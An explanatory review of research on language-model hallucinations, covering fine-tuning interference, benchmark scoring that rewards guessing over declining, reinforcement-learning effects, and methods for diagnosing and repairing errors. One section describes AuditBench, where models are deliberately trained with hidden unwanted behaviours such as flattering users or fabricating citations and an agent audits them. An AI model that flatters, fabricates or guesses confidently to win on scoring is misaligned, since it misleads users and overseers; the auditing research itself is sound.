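Fine-tuning a model on new facts could damage its knowledge of old ones in several ways. It might teach the model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones because the network represents them similarly.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena). Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the questions, countries and amount of training were the same, and the model learned all the invented facts.

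| Explanation | Realistic names compared with random identifiers | Effect of adding more facts |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | Similar damage | Depends on exposure to new facts, whatever the names |
| Limited capacity | Similar damage | Damage grows for both |
| Interference | More damage from realistic names | Damage grows mainly for realistic names |

The results match the last row. With 10,000 invented places, the model lost 10.3 points on real places when the invented ones had realistic names and 2.1 points when they had random identifiers. With a million, it lost 39 points and at most 4 points, respectively. Since the model could learn a million random identifiers with so little harm, it can't have run out of capacity at 10,000 realistic names.

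The team also made hybrid names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. The damage was 7.2 points with one replacement and 3.8 with two, which matches how the names ranked in resemblance to real cities in the network's activations before fine-tuning. Replacing the real countries with invented ones made little difference, so the overlap that matters seems to be between the places.

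Their mathematical account treats a stored fact as a link between the activations for a name, written $k$, and an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan:

$$\Delta\,\text{score}(\text{Greece} \mid \text{Milan}) \;\propto\; k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$$

The more similar the two sets of activations are, the larger the push. After enough pushes, Greece overtakes Italy as the model's answer. The account predicts the order of the four kinds of name but not the size of the differences. Average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for realistic names and 0.45 for random identifiers, a much smaller gap than the tenfold difference in damage at a million facts. The two results may still be compatible, since a push does no visible harm until a wrong answer overtakes the right one.

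The case against the capacity explanation is strong, but the case against a habit of answering is weaker. A model could learn to make up countries for strings that start with "Loc_" without doing the same for Milan, and a habit learned on realistic names could spread more easily. Kaplan and colleagues also counted only previously correct answers that became wrong. They didn't measure how often a guess replaced "I don't know" on questions whose answers the model never knew, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, although a habit of answering should mainly affect those questions.

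They also do not show whether the old facts are gone or just harder to recall. The re-elicitation test could help distinguish the two. If a model that now places Milan in Greece answers "Italy" under most other wordings of the question, fine-tuning has probably damaged recall but left the stored fact in place.

### Why guessing pays

Interference explains how a correct answer can become false, but not why a model guesses when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to the way tests score answers. When a test scores only accuracy, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns none.

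Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - L(1-p)$$

If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being correct has a positive expected score only if $p > L/(1+L)$. Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9.

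| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that a response with factual errors could earn 5 or 6 while an unhelpful refusal earns 3 or 4.

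The scoring method can change how models rank, as it does for two of OpenAI's smaller models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, it scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore reflected its willingness to decline, and there was no sign that it knew less.

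The 2026 paper also tests whether ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. In this method, the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows the results when the question doesn't include the scoring rules.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Score with a penalty of 1, without the check | Score with a penalty of 1, with it |
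|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, yet a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the model lower with it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. In their experiment, when the question stated the penalty, the check improved scores at every penalty tested. Without the check, all four models were still not cautious enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where they scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

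The experiment is good evidence that popular tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that these rewards caused the guessing in any particular model, because it changes how people score a finished model, not its training. A developer might reject the consistency check because of its effect on accuracy, or because it requires several responses to each question. Testing whether the rewards cause guessing requires training the same model with different rewards.

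### What happens when training never rewards "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran an experiment close to this test. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point. "I don't know" earned 1 point if the problem had no answer and 0 if it had one. In the standard version, every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a point.

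In the other version, the team replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering real problems. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The altered version omits the starting number. A model given the standard training assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits, but so does 21 if the list had 35 numbers. A model trained partly on unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

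Standard training made all four models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. For example, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. When the training data included unanswerable problems, three of the four models declined more often than they had before training. The table compares each model trained with and without these problems.

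| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on ordinary school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model learned to decline most unanswerable problems only when they made up about 30% of its training data. When they made up half, some models lost much more accuracy. Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

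Since the two versions differ only in a tenth of the training problems, this is strong evidence that the choice of problems, together with the reward, determines whether these models decline to answer. It is weaker evidence for Shi and colleagues' claim that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were about mathematics. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, may also decline many factual questions that it could answer, and the study did not test this.

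A response counted as declining only if it put "I don't know" in the required format, so a model that explained what was missing and then gave a conditional answer would have counted as hallucinating. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% didn't meet their criteria, so the training probably rewarded the model for declining some problems that had answers.

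*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes TruthRL, a 2025 method whose reward treats correct answers, false answers and expressions of uncertainty as three separate outcomes. TruthRL substantially reduced hallucination rates on several tasks, as we would expect if the usual binary reward contributes to guessing.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The same kind of training produces reasoning models, and some early ones hallucinated more often than models trained without it. Researchers have since reached conflicting conclusions about the cause. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one study in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, while either stage alone tended to increase them. In another, reinforcement learning often increased them even after fine-tuning.

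Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, argue that most such comparisons can't settle the question. Two finished models usually differ in their data, rewards and training methods, so a higher error rate in the reasoning model may have nothing to do with reasoning. They propose a stricter test. If $\Delta R$ is the change in reasoning ability and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, a single intervention has to produce both

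$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that researchers would consider meaningful, chosen in advance. For a training experiment, both models must start from the same checkpoint and differ only in the intervention. In the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues reviewed, no comparison established such an effect. They stress that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that reasoning training is safe. The study by Shi and colleagues may look like a counterexample, but it measured whether models declined unanswerable questions and didn't measure how accurately they answered factual ones.

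On factual accuracy, some of the best evidence points the other way. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares several training methods on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the results for accuracy on four sets of factual questions:

| Model and training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
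| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, before | 54.9% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 3.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 57.7% | 25.4% | 25.7% | 3.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 49.4% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 51.8% | 23.7% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
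| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 59.9% | 34.1% | 22.3% | 3.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first three sets for every model but hardly changed it on SimpleQA, the hardest set. Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain the largest gains, because supervised fine-tuning also teaches a format and never improved accuracy on Natural Questions by as much as 3 points. These results suggest that reinforcement learning helped the models recall facts they had already stored but did little for facts they lacked.

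That is compatible with what Shi and colleagues found. The same training could improve a model's recall and also make it less willing to decline. The model would then answer more questions correctly, but it would also give more false answers to questions it can't answer. Accuracy figures alone would show only the improvement. To see both effects, researchers would also have to count wrong answers and refusals at each checkpoint, on answerable and unanswerable factual questions.

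## How can a diagnosis be checked?

It is easy to think of a plausible cause for a wrong answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many plausible stories can explain any behaviour after the fact. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim about an internal cause is reliable enough for debugging only if some result could prove it wrong.

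A good diagnosis should predict errors on new inputs and predict which intervention will correct them. That intervention should work better than a matched control, which is a similar change that leaves the suspected cause alone. The results should also fit the diagnosis better than they fit a rival explanation.

### Testing an invented diagnosis

Suppose a developer notices that a model gives the wrong birth year for 40 scientists, and that in many cases it gives the birth year of a more famous scientist with the same surname. The developer's diagnosis is that the model has stored the right year but produces the more famous scientist's year instead.

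The original 40 errors can't test the diagnosis, because the developer used them to form it. The developer picks 200 new scientists, 100 with a famous namesake and 100 without, and matches the two groups on Wikipedia page views. As the diagnosis predicted, the model gets more years wrong in the group with namesakes (45, against 20 in the other), and 30 of those 45 wrong years belong to the namesake.

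Next, the developer asks about those 45 people again, adding a phrase that rules out the namesake, such as "the chemist, not the physicist". The matched control is a phrase of the same length that fits both people, such as "the scientist, not the politician". The invented results are:

| Question | Right year | Namesake's year | Another wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| With a phrase that rules out the namesake | 24 | 3 | 18 |
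| With a phrase that fits both people | 4 | 27 | 14 |

The control is necessary because almost any change to a prompt will correct some unstable answers. If the phrase that fits both people had also produced about 24 right answers, the improvement would not be evidence that confusion between namesakes caused the errors. A large improvement doesn't establish a cause by itself, since steering corrected most of the web agent's hallucinated actions without showing why the agent made them.

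The main rival explanation is that the model never learned these birth years and uses the namesake's year as a guess. In that case, the model would also make more errors for people with namesakes, but it should give a different wrong year when the namesake is ruled out. In the table, each explanation seems right for some of the people. The model gave the right year for 24 of them, far more than it could plausibly have guessed, but it may never have learned the year for many of the other 21. Kaplan and colleagues used similar reasoning to separate interference from limited capacity.

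A diagnosis can also fail because the measurement behind it is faulty. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways that measurements inside a network can produce a plausible number instead of an obvious error. For example, if an outcome is already at its maximum, activation patching can't raise it further, and the measured effect may switch unpredictably between positive and negative. Reblitz-Richardson recommends calibrating each method on positive controls, cases where the right result is known in advance.

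### Planting a fault on purpose

The cause of a real hallucination is rarely certain, so researchers sometimes create a fault themselves and check whether a diagnostic method finds it. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this when they used invented facts to test training data attribution.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed example from image recognition. The team trained a network to tell birds from dogs, but placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds. When shown backgrounds with no animal, it matched 97% of them to the animal they had been paired with. The team then tested 15 methods that produce heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer.

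The maps highlighted the background, but how strong this result is depends on the scoring. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, but high scores were easier to get because that standard was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background.

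The methods were much less useful for other faults. When the team gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the right labels. This isn't very surprising, because a map shows which parts of a picture the network used, not what it learned from a label. Influence functions looked more promising in the team's initial tests. Some heat map methods also produced nearly the same picture after the team randomized the network's upper layers, so they couldn't have revealed damage there.

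The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The testers saw the network's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. Median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound network and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels. Most testers rejected the mislabeled network because of its answers, not its heat maps. The network that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, and some testers still recommended it, although the heat maps showed this fault best. People may rely more on explanations in subjects where they can't judge the answers themselves.

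### Planted faults in language models

Researchers had been running similar tests on text for years. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies, some of which had created faults in text classifiers by adding wrong labels or using too little training data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models.

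In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for large language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering the user or making up citations. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

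With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective addition was a tool that used a second model to write many varied openings for the faulty model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the inside of the network helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on a comparable group trained on conversations. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

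These figures may be slightly too high for fabricated citations, because Sheshadri and colleagues used that behaviour and five others while developing their tools. With ten guesses, the agent could also be right by chance. A good control would be to run the agent on the ordinary Llama model and count how often its guesses matched one of the 14 behaviours.

A bigger limitation for diagnosing hallucinations is that the agent had to find out what a model does wrong, not why. The researchers could use the same models for a harder test. Because they know how they trained each one, they could ask the agent whether the behaviour came from conversations or documents, and which kind of retraining would remove it.

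A planted fault can test a diagnostic method only if the model really has the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its rate and that of the ordinary Qwen3-14B also had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. The other six may have the behaviour in a weaker form, but a method that finds nothing in them hasn't necessarily failed.

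### Does a successful edit show where the fault was?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that editing a model is an unreliable way to check where it stores a fact. Researchers often edit the model at the suspected location and take a changed answer as evidence that the location is right.

They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", their model, GPT-J, assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the name reduced this to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back:

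$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 46%, the tracing effect would be about 0.5, and researchers would usually conclude that those layers carry much of the fact. Separately, the team edited one feed-forward layer with a method called ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in that answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

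They did this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing various layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. They didn't, as the share of the variation in success that each factor explained makes clear:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the team edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect there | 1.6% |
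| Both | 94.8% |

This result is weaker than it looks because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

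Causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, which isn't necessarily the best place to edit that fact. One suggested explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. Tracing may therefore locate a fact correctly even when it is a poor guide to editing, and a successful edit doesn't confirm a location.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows which parts of a model control truthfulness. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and steered those heads towards truthful answers. This worked much better than steering 16 random heads as a matched control, which would normally count as strong evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

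However, they had calculated the steering directions from the same activations they used to choose the heads, which gave the chosen heads an advantage. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five worked just as well. A trained edit may be powerful enough to add truthful behaviour almost anywhere, so the chosen heads could still play a special part. But the experiment shows that being able to change a model's answers by editing certain heads is very weak evidence that those heads play a special part.

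#### What later work found

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that edits guided by causal tracing are often no better than updating the whole model, but argue that the problem is how researchers choose where to edit. They looked for the layers where the model first adds the fact to its activations, rather than looking only at the effect on the final answer. For athletes, they trained probes to predict each person's sport and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

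They then trained models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. To check that the edits weren't tied to the original question's format, they also asked the question in multiple-choice form. Edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over to the new format much better than the other edits did. They were also harder to undo. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited according to causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly erased facts about the other half, while models edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

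This is a good reply because the controls included random parts of the network of the same size. But the advantage was small when the team changed the sport of every basketball player, and the relearning test was informative for only one task. Testing an edit with questions in a different format is useful for diagnosis. If the old answer comes back, the edit probably changed how the model expresses the fact and left the stored fact in place.

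Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, give another reason not to infer a fact's location from a successful edit. They found that editing the same layer for every fact works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each. On one set of questions, Llama 2 7B gave 96.7% of the new answers after edits to a fixed layer and 96.9% after edits to the best layer for each fact. The gap was wider for GPT-2 XL on biographies, at 82.6% and 89.0%, but editing the layer suggested by causal tracing achieved only 68.9%. The best layer to edit therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the fact.

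Tracing and editing can still agree on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that both point to the early and middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name. This is consistent with the main result of Hase and colleagues, which concerns differences between individual facts. The evidence for tracing is weakest when it is used to locate a single fact, which is what someone diagnosing one wrong answer needs to do.

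### Can a model do the diagnosis?

Checking each error by hand is slow, so researchers have begun training models to diagnose hallucinations automatically. The main question is where the "correct" diagnoses used for training and scoring come from.

In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (AAAI, 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect, locate, explain and correct hallucinations. They had language models write questions and answers about Wikipedia articles, then inserted errors into some of the answers, for example by changing "red rose" to "pink rose" or altering one step of a calculation. This produced 18,453 examples, about a third of which contained hallucinations.

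The researchers know where these errors are because they planted them in finished text. Errors such as the pink rose therefore didn't arise as a model wrote its answer, and the explanations in the data cover why an answer conflicts with its source, not why a model would give that answer. Training rewarded a complete report in the required format, the right verdict and the right location, but it didn't reward a correct explanation.

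The model detected hallucinations well for its size. Its average F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 79.7 across seven datasets, compared with 76.7 before training and 82.6 for OpenAI's o4-mini. On a separate diagnosis test of 285 summaries, it recognised 92.3% as faulty and scored 58.7% for locating the error. Every summary in that test contained a hallucination, so a program that always answered "faulty" would have scored 100% on recognition. The abstract lists "causal explanation" as part of the task, but Liu and colleagues scored only detection, location and correction.

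HART, the system that finds evidence about false statements, also assigns causes to them. Liang collected hallucinations from two open models and labelled each with one of five "error mechanisms": entity mismatch, overgeneralisation, reasoning failure, context leakage or fabrication heuristic. A language model drafted the labels and people refined them. Any batch on which the model and the people disagreed too often was relabelled.

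The classifier that learned these labels was 83.3% accurate, but about 84% of the labels are "fabrication heuristic", so a program that always gave this answer would do about as well. The label also adds little beyond the fact that the model made something up, which would fit an encoding failure, a recall failure or a habit of guessing. HART's search is more useful. It ranked suitable evidence first for 80% of one model's hallucinations and 75% of the other's. This evidence helps with correcting a statement but doesn't explain why the model made it.

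Even perfect agreement with the labels would have shown only that a classifier judges text as the annotators do. The annotators, like the physicians who audited medical errors, had to infer the cause from the finished text. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 explanations of internal features that an automatic judge had scored zero. It attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor machine-written labels and 11% to the judge. Only 27% were clear mistakes by the model being tested.

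Tests with known causes are more informative. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes one for equipment monitoring, with 260 simulated incidents. Four small language models named the right cause in 47 to 59% of the incidents. Conventional detection software named it in 90%, even though the models also had the software's evidence. When the software supplied the cause, the same models' explanations passed a set of automatic checks in 1,296 of 1,300 cases. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model can find the cause itself.

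Researchers could build a similar test for hallucinations by removing a document from the prompt, corrupting an answer key or fine-tuning a model on facts that interfere with old ones. They would give the diagnosing model the resulting errors, and it would name the fault and predict which of several repairs would work. Researchers could then carry out the repairs and score the predictions without an annotator's opinion about the cause.

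## Does retraining on observed failures remove their cause?

Developers usually respond to a list of wrong answers by training the model on the right ones. If DeepSeek-V3's developers fine-tuned it on Adam Kalai's real birthday, it would almost certainly stop answering 3 July. If the error arose only because the parameters lacked the date, that training would remove the cause. But if the model answers because Kalai's name is familiar, it will keep inventing birthdays for other computer scientists.

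### Why passing the old cases proves little

The argument that retraining treats symptoms has two premises. The first is that developers see only a sample of a model's failures. A developer who finds 40 scientists for whom the model gives a namesake's birth year has probably not found them all, and users will ask about the others.

The other premise is that many different parameter changes would correct the sampled failures, but only some of them would correct the rest. For small changes, correcting one answer puts roughly one condition on the parameters. Correcting 40 answers puts about 40 conditions on a model that may have 8 billion parameters, so a vast number of different changes would correct all 40.

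A model with two parameters can show the problem. Suppose one controls how much weight the model gives to details that distinguish namesakes, and the other controls how strongly it favours the year 1912. The developer has seen one error, on a question whose right answer was 1912. The table shows how much each of three possible changes improves the right answer's score relative to its closest rival. Correcting each error requires an improvement of 1.

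| Change | Observed error (right answer 1912) | Unseen namesake error (right answer 1875) | Unrelated question (right answer 1930, closest rival 1912) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on distinguishing details | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Stronger preference for 1912 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half of each | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

All three changes correct the observed error, but only putting more weight on distinguishing details corrects the unseen one. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would make half of each change, because both parameters affect the observed answer equally. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about editing facts. Many candidate models fit the edits and the data don't determine which is right, so the choice depends on poorly understood biases in the algorithm.

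If both premises hold, passing the old cases doesn't show that the cause is gone. I think this argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the cause remains, since training on the 40 scientists might have taught the model to tell namesakes apart. The argument also matters little when the fault concerns a single fact, because there is no wider class of errors to worry about.

### When changing the data treats the cause

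If a flaw in the training data caused the errors, correcting the flaw and retraining addresses the cause directly. Ai2 tried this when it removed training examples that gave its model the wrong knowledge cutoff. In this kind of repair, the developer uses the failed questions to find the flaw but doesn't need to train the model on them.

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They deliberately swapped some training labels between similar classes, such as 1s and 7s or cats and dogs, and the networks' errors then clustered in those classes. They used half the errors to search for harmful training examples and kept the other half to test the repair.

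The search trains a copy of the network on the right answers to the failures and checks which of the original training examples become less probable. The score of example $z$ is

$$r(z) = \log p(z \mid \text{original network}) - \log p(z \mid \text{copy})$$

A picture of a 7 with the label "1" should score highly, because as the model gets better at recognising 7s, it gives that label a lower probability. If the label's probability falls from 80% to 20%, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the score is zero.

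Removing the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuning on the rest corrected many of the held-out errors without reducing accuracy on images the network already classified correctly. Memorisation can't explain this, because the repaired network never trained on the failed images. In a preliminary comparison, training directly on the failures corrected more of the held-out errors, but left accuracy on previously correct images 6% lower for digits and 21% lower for photographs than removing data did. Combining the two methods gave the best balance.

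Removing the most visibly flawed data didn't always correct the most errors. When the team added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes, removing all the noisy images hardly helped. The search mostly selected other examples, such as badly drawn digits, and removing those corrected more errors.

Tanno and colleagues assume that the data is at fault and do not address other causes, such as poor optimisation. Their networks were also small, and each image had only ten possible labels. Finding the harmful passages among the hundreds of millions in a language model's training data is much harder, and to fix an encoding failure, the developer has to add text rather than remove it.

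### What would count as a real repair?

The most direct test is to try the retrained model on new cases of the same kind, which the developer should set aside before training. The number of cases matters because a model that passes all of 60 new cases could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

It is harder to decide which cases are of the same kind. Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, propose a way to check this, using medical images. They group errors by their gradients, so that errors in the same group need similar changes to the parameters. They then fine-tune the network on one group and test it on unseen errors from every group. If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy on unseen errors from group $j$ after training on group $i$, the group gets two scores:

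$$\text{learnability}_i = A_{ii} \qquad\qquad \text{independence}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i}\,(A_{ii} - A_{ij})$$

A high learnability score means that the errors in a group share a remedy, and a high independence score means that this remedy doesn't fix the other groups. When the network classified images of bowel tissue as benign or malignant, the gradient groups averaged 0.92 for learnability and 0.69 for independence, while random groups averaged 0.42 and 0.00. The same test could be used to check whether a language model has separate problems with namesakes and with obscure people. If it does, training on some of the namesake errors should correct other namesake errors and leave most of the errors about obscure people in place.

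Henn and colleagues also argue that a repaired model must keep the answers it already had right. Their results for the tissue images show how easily it can lose them:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on unseen errors, by group | Accuracy on previously correct images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| One group of errors | 92–100% | 81% | 77% |
| One group, plus correct images | 88–99% | 91% | 86% |
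| All groups of errors | 40–87% | 19% | 24% |
| All groups, plus correct images | 25–80% | 90% | 88% |

In the rows for one group, accuracy on unseen errors is measured on the group that the network trained on. Including correct images prevented most of the damage, but every repair still made the network less accurate overall. The original network was right 91% of the time, so losing a tenth of its correct answers lowered accuracy more than the repair raised it. By contrast, on a set of ultrasound images, training on all the errors plus correct images raised overall accuracy from 59% to 78%.

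A model can also pass the test on unseen errors by taking a shortcut. When there are only two possible answers, all the errors in a group may have the same right answer, and the network can learn to give that answer for anything that looks similar. If the test counts only false statements, a language model can similarly pass by declining every question of the relevant kind.

#### How many errors does a repair introduce?

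A developer who rechecks only the old failures can easily miss errors that the repair introduced. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets. In just 11 of 63 cases, a method corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing overall accuracy.

In general, methods that changed the network more corrected more errors but also introduced more. Editable Training corrected 36.5% of the original network's errors on the CIFAR10S image set. The original network had got 34.5% of the images wrong, so the corrections amounted to about 12.6% of all images. The method also introduced errors on about 12.4% of all images, so overall accuracy hardly changed. GenMuNN introduced almost no new errors but corrected nothing on four of the five sets.

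The methods also did worse on larger networks. Apricot, which adjusts a network's parameters by comparing it with several others trained on parts of the data, corrected over 70% of a small digit classifier's errors but only 2.6% on CIFAR10S. On the largest set, it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The study by You and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so we can't use its figures to predict how many regressions a language model would have. But they are a good reason to count regressions, especially since fine-tuning a language model on new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones.

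#### Does the repair last?

A repair that hides a fault may fail when something else changes. Anthropic's workaround for the missing tokens worked until engineers removed it, which exposed the compiler bug it had been hiding. To check a retrained model for the same problem, developers can keep the new cases and run them again after the next round of training.

Later training can damage real knowledge too, so the loss of repaired answers needs to be compared with the loss of similar answers that never needed repair. If a model loses 30% of each, the repair was no more fragile than the model's other knowledge. If it loses 30% of the repaired answers but only 5% of the others, the old cause is probably still there.

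### Two repairs at IBM

Shbita and colleagues describe how they traced two weaknesses to missing or badly prepared training data. Both involve writing code rather than stating facts, but they are useful because the diagnoses rest on very different evidence.

In code infilling, a model writes the missing middle of a program, given the text before and after the gap. Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct solved only 15% of tasks with a single missing line on the first attempt. Its code was largely correct, but the indentation was often wrong, which can break a program in a language such as Python.

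The errors pointed to how IBM had prepared the training examples. The team had split programs at logical boundaries in the code, so the missing sections rarely contained indentation and the model hadn't learned to reproduce it. The team then split the code at random places instead and fine-tuned the model on the new examples.

| Missing section | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 15% | 72% |
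| Several lines | 6% | 45% |
| A random stretch of code | 1.5% | 56% |

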